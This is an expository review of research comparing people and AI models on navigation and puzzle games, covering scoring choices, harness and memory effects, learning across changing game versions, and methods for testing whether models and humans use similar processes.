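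*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, includes guidance on comparing models with people that would be just as useful for navigation games. Under the standard, developers should report the average person's result or use the same measure for both sides, and otherwise explain their choice. They should also report how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how the researchers recruited them.

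Comparing models with the best people makes sense for testing whether people have any skill that models still lack. Ordinary people, including those who get lost, are a better comparison for testing whether models represent places as people do. But the average human result reflects effort as well as ability. The rules for selecting records allow for people who finished only one round, and a few people who quit early could pull the average down for reasons unrelated to how people think.

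None of this measures spatial ability directly. An average of 43.6 could come from a mix of excellent and very poor navigators, as in the wormhole experiments, where some people never learned their maze. A researcher could first give everyone a short, separate test, such as pointing to an unseen landmark, and then report game scores for weak, middling and strong navigators. The results might show that a model resembles only one of these groups.

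### Effort, tools and the choice of score

The students were paid for taking part, and those with the highest scores were paid more. Even so, some of the best players seem to have stopped trying. In Model Auditor, a player can run up to 40 tests on an unknown machine before predicting how it will behave, and every round has a new machine. Over five rounds, one of the two best human players ran 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests, and the other ran 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. A player who runs no tests on a new machine is more or less guessing. Li and colleagues point out that the counts don't show whether the cause was effort, confidence, frustration or something else. Boredom in later rounds is a possible cause that wouldn't affect a model.

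The models also had better tools in this game. The students weren't allowed to use code, while OpenCode lets a model write and run programs. Claude Opus 5 wrote one that searched for a formula matching the machine's behaviour, then used algebra to check whether any other formula would fit. It scored 100 in both rounds where it worked this way, while the best student's highest score was 70. This is a fair test of what a model can do with its usual tools, but weak evidence that the model reasons better than a student, who might have written the same program if code had been allowed.

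The comparison also depends on whether a report uses the peak score or the average over all rounds. In Roommates, a game about assigning tenants to shared rooms, the best human record had a peak of 100 and an average of −4.7. This player must have done very badly in the other rounds, which the peak doesn't show. Using the peak instead of the average favours players who take risks over steady ones, which is why the people with the best peaks were behind both models on average. In a game like *Haunted House*, where a single mistake is fatal, the average is the better guide.

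### Harnesses and transcripts

Moving Claude Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code raised its peak from 74.5 to 81.8, taking it from just below the best five people to above the best three. GPT-5.6 Sol gained even more, from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Li and colleagues suggest that models do better in these harnesses because their developers trained them to work there.

A fair comparison also has to account for access to the transcript. One simple harness gives the model the complete record of earlier rounds and nothing else. Compared with no memory, it raised Claude Opus 5's overall peak from 53.4 to 60.9 and its average from 36.6 to 48.2. In Dungeon, the model's peak rose from 29.0 to 71.0. GPT-5 Mini's overall peak stayed at 48.7, and only its average improved. The record evidently helps some models more than others.

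Students had to remember earlier rounds, or perhaps write things down, since Li and colleagues mention a ban on code and AI tools but not on pen and paper. No harness exactly matches a student with a notepad. Researchers can get closer by testing both people and models twice, first with memory only and then with the full transcript and a place to draw. They would have to limit how much of the transcript the model sees in the first test, which only crudely imitates forgetting. The second test is easier to arrange and probably fairer. If people with a transcript caught up with the models, or the models caught up with people, the original gap was largely about memory.

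### The same game again, or a new version

Half of the 20 games are identical in every round. In the other half, the researchers change the characters, objects or layout each round but keep the underlying rules. This separates learning the answers from learning the rules. A player who gets the same haunted house ten times can memorise where the ghost is, but if the house changes each time, the player can improve only by using the clues better.

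To measure the difference, Li and colleagues also ran the changing games with the changes switched off. The table shows how many points per round the models gained over ten rounds.

| Model and harness | Same version every round | New version every round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
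| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Claude Sonnet 5 learned fastest when nothing changed, but it learned less than half as fast when the versions changed. In one game, for example, every round brings new bosses, and the objects on each boss's desk indicate which actions will please that boss. Claude Opus 5 had learned to use these clues and scored the maximum of 137 in one late round. Sonnet 5 tried out actions on each new boss instead and scored 67 on the same version.

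Differences of half a point per round mean little with three runs per game. The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol is much larger, but it disappears in Codex, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

The students also played the changing games, but not versions without changes, so we don't know whether people slow down in the same way. Dungeon and Castaway are among the games that stay the same, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone gets better at mapping new places. Its generator can produce new layouts, though, and the test would be easy to add.

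### Repeating and recovering

Li and colleagues also compared how people and models play. They first measured how much of one round a player repeats in the next, using the formula

similarity = 2M / (a + b)

Here a and b are the numbers of actions in the two rounds, and M is the number of actions in matching stretches. For example, a player might go north, go east, take a key and go south in one round, then go north, east, south and west in the next. The matching stretches are "north, east" and "south", so M is 3 and the similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. The average similarity was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for models.

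The second measure is recovery. After a round that went worse than the one before, people reached a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for models. Li and colleagues take this to mean that people change strategy more readily, while models stick with something that works reasonably well.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is lopsided. The people are the best three in each game, while the model is always Claude Opus 5, run with six ways of handling memory, one of which keeps nothing between rounds. A player with no memory of the last round will repeat many of its moves. The comparison also leaves out the stronger harnesses, OpenCode and Claude Code. The researchers chose the people for their high peaks, which favours those who happened to set a new best after a bad round.

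People recovered after 13 of 39 bad rounds. The 95% interval for this rate, calculated the same way as for *Haunted House*, runs from 21% to 49%, which includes the models' 22%. The true uncertainty is larger because the same few players contributed several rounds each.

People and models also did best in different games. In GemForge, the gem-making game, the best human score was 99.9, against 50.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. In RedEye, where a player has to piece together clues and then carry out a rescue in the right order, Opus 5.5 scored 86.7 and the best student 60. Li and colleagues conclude that the best people are better at finding new strategies, and models are better at long sequences and precise calculation. However, Claude Opus 5 scored 93.9 in GemForge when it used Claude Code. Since different software nearly closed the gap, it is unlikely to reflect a basic difference between people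 and models.

### Learning to trap a cat

In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (August 2026), Guo, Ju and colleagues looked more closely at how play changes with experience. They had people and language-model agents play small versions of board games many times. In one spatial game, CircleCat, the player tries to trap a cat before it reaches the edge of a board of hexagons. Each turn, the player places one wall, and the cat then moves one step.

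Beginners tend to block the cell nearest to the cat. It is often better to close a gap further away that several escape routes share. The researchers score each possible wall like this:

S = 3D + 1.5X + 0.05A + B

D is how many steps the wall adds to the cat's shortest way out, X is how many exits it cuts off, and A is how many cells it puts out of reach. B is 20 if the cat can no longer escape, and otherwise 0. If the nearest wall adds one step, cuts off one exit and puts four cells out of reach, it scores 3 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 4.7. A wall further away that adds one step, cuts off six exits and puts 20 cells out of reach scores 3 + 9 + 1 = 13. Beginners tend to choose the nearest cell, which is the worse move in a position like this, so the researchers count how often a player chooses a better one.

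Nine people played at least 11 games of CircleCat each. Between their first three games and their last three, all nine got better at cutting off exits and at lengthening the cat's route, and eight got better at shrinking the area it could reach. If each person had been equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance of all nine improving on a given measure would have been 1 in 512. People also improved in the other two games, Four in a Row and a small version of Othello.

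The four agents, all of which kept notes on their play, improved for a while and then often got worse again. One of them, CEL, had correctly written in its notes that it should close gaps shared by several escape routes. But in its 50th game, it waited too long, blocking one exit when the cat was already one step from the top edge, and lost. It added to its notes, then lost the next game in almost the same way.

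Win rates alone would have shown almost none of this. The typical person won 20% of both their first ten and their last ten CircleCat games, and most of the agents never won in either period. If people's walls improved but their results didn't, the formula may not capture what wins the game. Alternatively, ten games may be too few to show a small improvement in a hard game.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Guo and colleagues don't name the language model the agents used, so we can't attribute the results to any particular one. The agents' first and last games were also more than 70 games apart, while many people played only a dozen or so. People might have slipped back into old habits too if they had played that long. The researchers also warn that people differed a good deal in attention, motivation and prior knowledge, and that some learned a strategy the test doesn't measure.

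### People, mice and a maze

*Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared people with mice. In an earlier experiment, ten mice had explored a maze of branching corridors in the dark, with water at one spot. The researchers built a virtual copy for 17 people, who could see only a tile and a half ahead. Unlike the mice, people had no natural reason to return home, so the researchers paid them for reaching the reward and then going back.

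In an hour, people collected 16.4 rewards on average and mice 18.6. About 30% of each group had a sudden insight, after which they moved through the maze much more efficiently. On their first trip, people took 6.4 minutes to find the reward and 1.8 to get home, while mice took 8.1 and 4.5, so both evidently kept some knowledge of where home was while they explored.

But people and mice differed in some ways. Some people, but no mice, followed the walls, a maze-solving trick they already knew that slowed them down here. People also mostly stopped exploring once they had a route to the reward, while the mice kept exploring. People's results varied about twice as much as the mice's.

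The only language model in the study was o1-mini, from 2024. It received a text description of what was directly in front, behind, left and right, and collected no rewards. When the researchers added its coordinates and the direction it was facing, it collected a few rewards in 600 steps, still fewer than people and mice did on average. The coordinates stand in for an animal's sense of movement, so giving them to the model seems fair. The length of the model's input limited it to 600 steps. A person moving at 1.5 tiles per second could cover up to 5,400 tiles in an hour, so the hourly totals for people and mice aren't a fair target for the model.

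o1-mini is a poor basis for judging current models. The comparison between people and mice is more useful here because it shows that two groups can have similar scores and some similar habits but use different strategies.

### What would show a similar process

Ying and colleagues expect a human-like system to show similar uncertainty to people and a similar variety of answers, as well as similar errors. They warn that these similarities concern only behaviour. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they distinguish the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Two systems can be alike in one of these respects but differ in the others.

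Comparing errors is a good place to start. Suppose a group of people and a model each escape from 60 of 100 haunted houses. If their losses were unrelated, they would have the same result in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of houses by chance. If they have the same result in 76%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, since (76 − 52)/(100 − 52) = 0.5. That would suggest that the same houses are hard for both.

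Some houses are hard for everyone, though, because they start with a forced guess. The test should leave those out and also compare people with the cautious program. If the program's losses match people's as closely as the model's do, the model isn't particularly human-like. The researchers would also need to know how well one group's results predict another's, because they can hardly expect a model to resemble people more than people resemble each other.

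Changing the conditions gives better evidence, because if people and models use the same process, the same changes should affect both. In the example house, the player has to combine a warning in B1 with a later one in C2. Researchers could add a long walk through quiet rooms between the two warnings. People would probably do worse, but a model that can reread the first warning might not, because it wouldn't depend on the memory that limits people. If both people and models did worse after the long walk, and both recovered when they could see the earlier messages, the case for a similar process would be stronger.

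Choices that don't affect the score are also useful, such as whether to move the apple or the kiwi. A model that moves the apple, as most people do, may have learned that preference from human writing or from a description of the experiment in its training data, so the researchers should use new objects and new wording. Repeated runs of one model also aren't equivalent to a sample of different people. If 98 people choose differently and a model makes the same choice 98 times, it may match the most common human choice without reproducing the range of choices people make.

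The most direct test would give people and models the same map probe. After each message, they would mark where the ghost and the key could be, then choose a move. Some players would keep several possibilities open, and others would settle on one too early. If a model marked the wrong rooms in the same situations as people, and its next moves made sense given those marks, that would be good evidence that it used a similar picture of the house. Asking players for marks might improve their play by making them think before they move, so some people and some models should play without marking. For an open model, researchers could also patch its internal activity and see whether the marks and moves change together.
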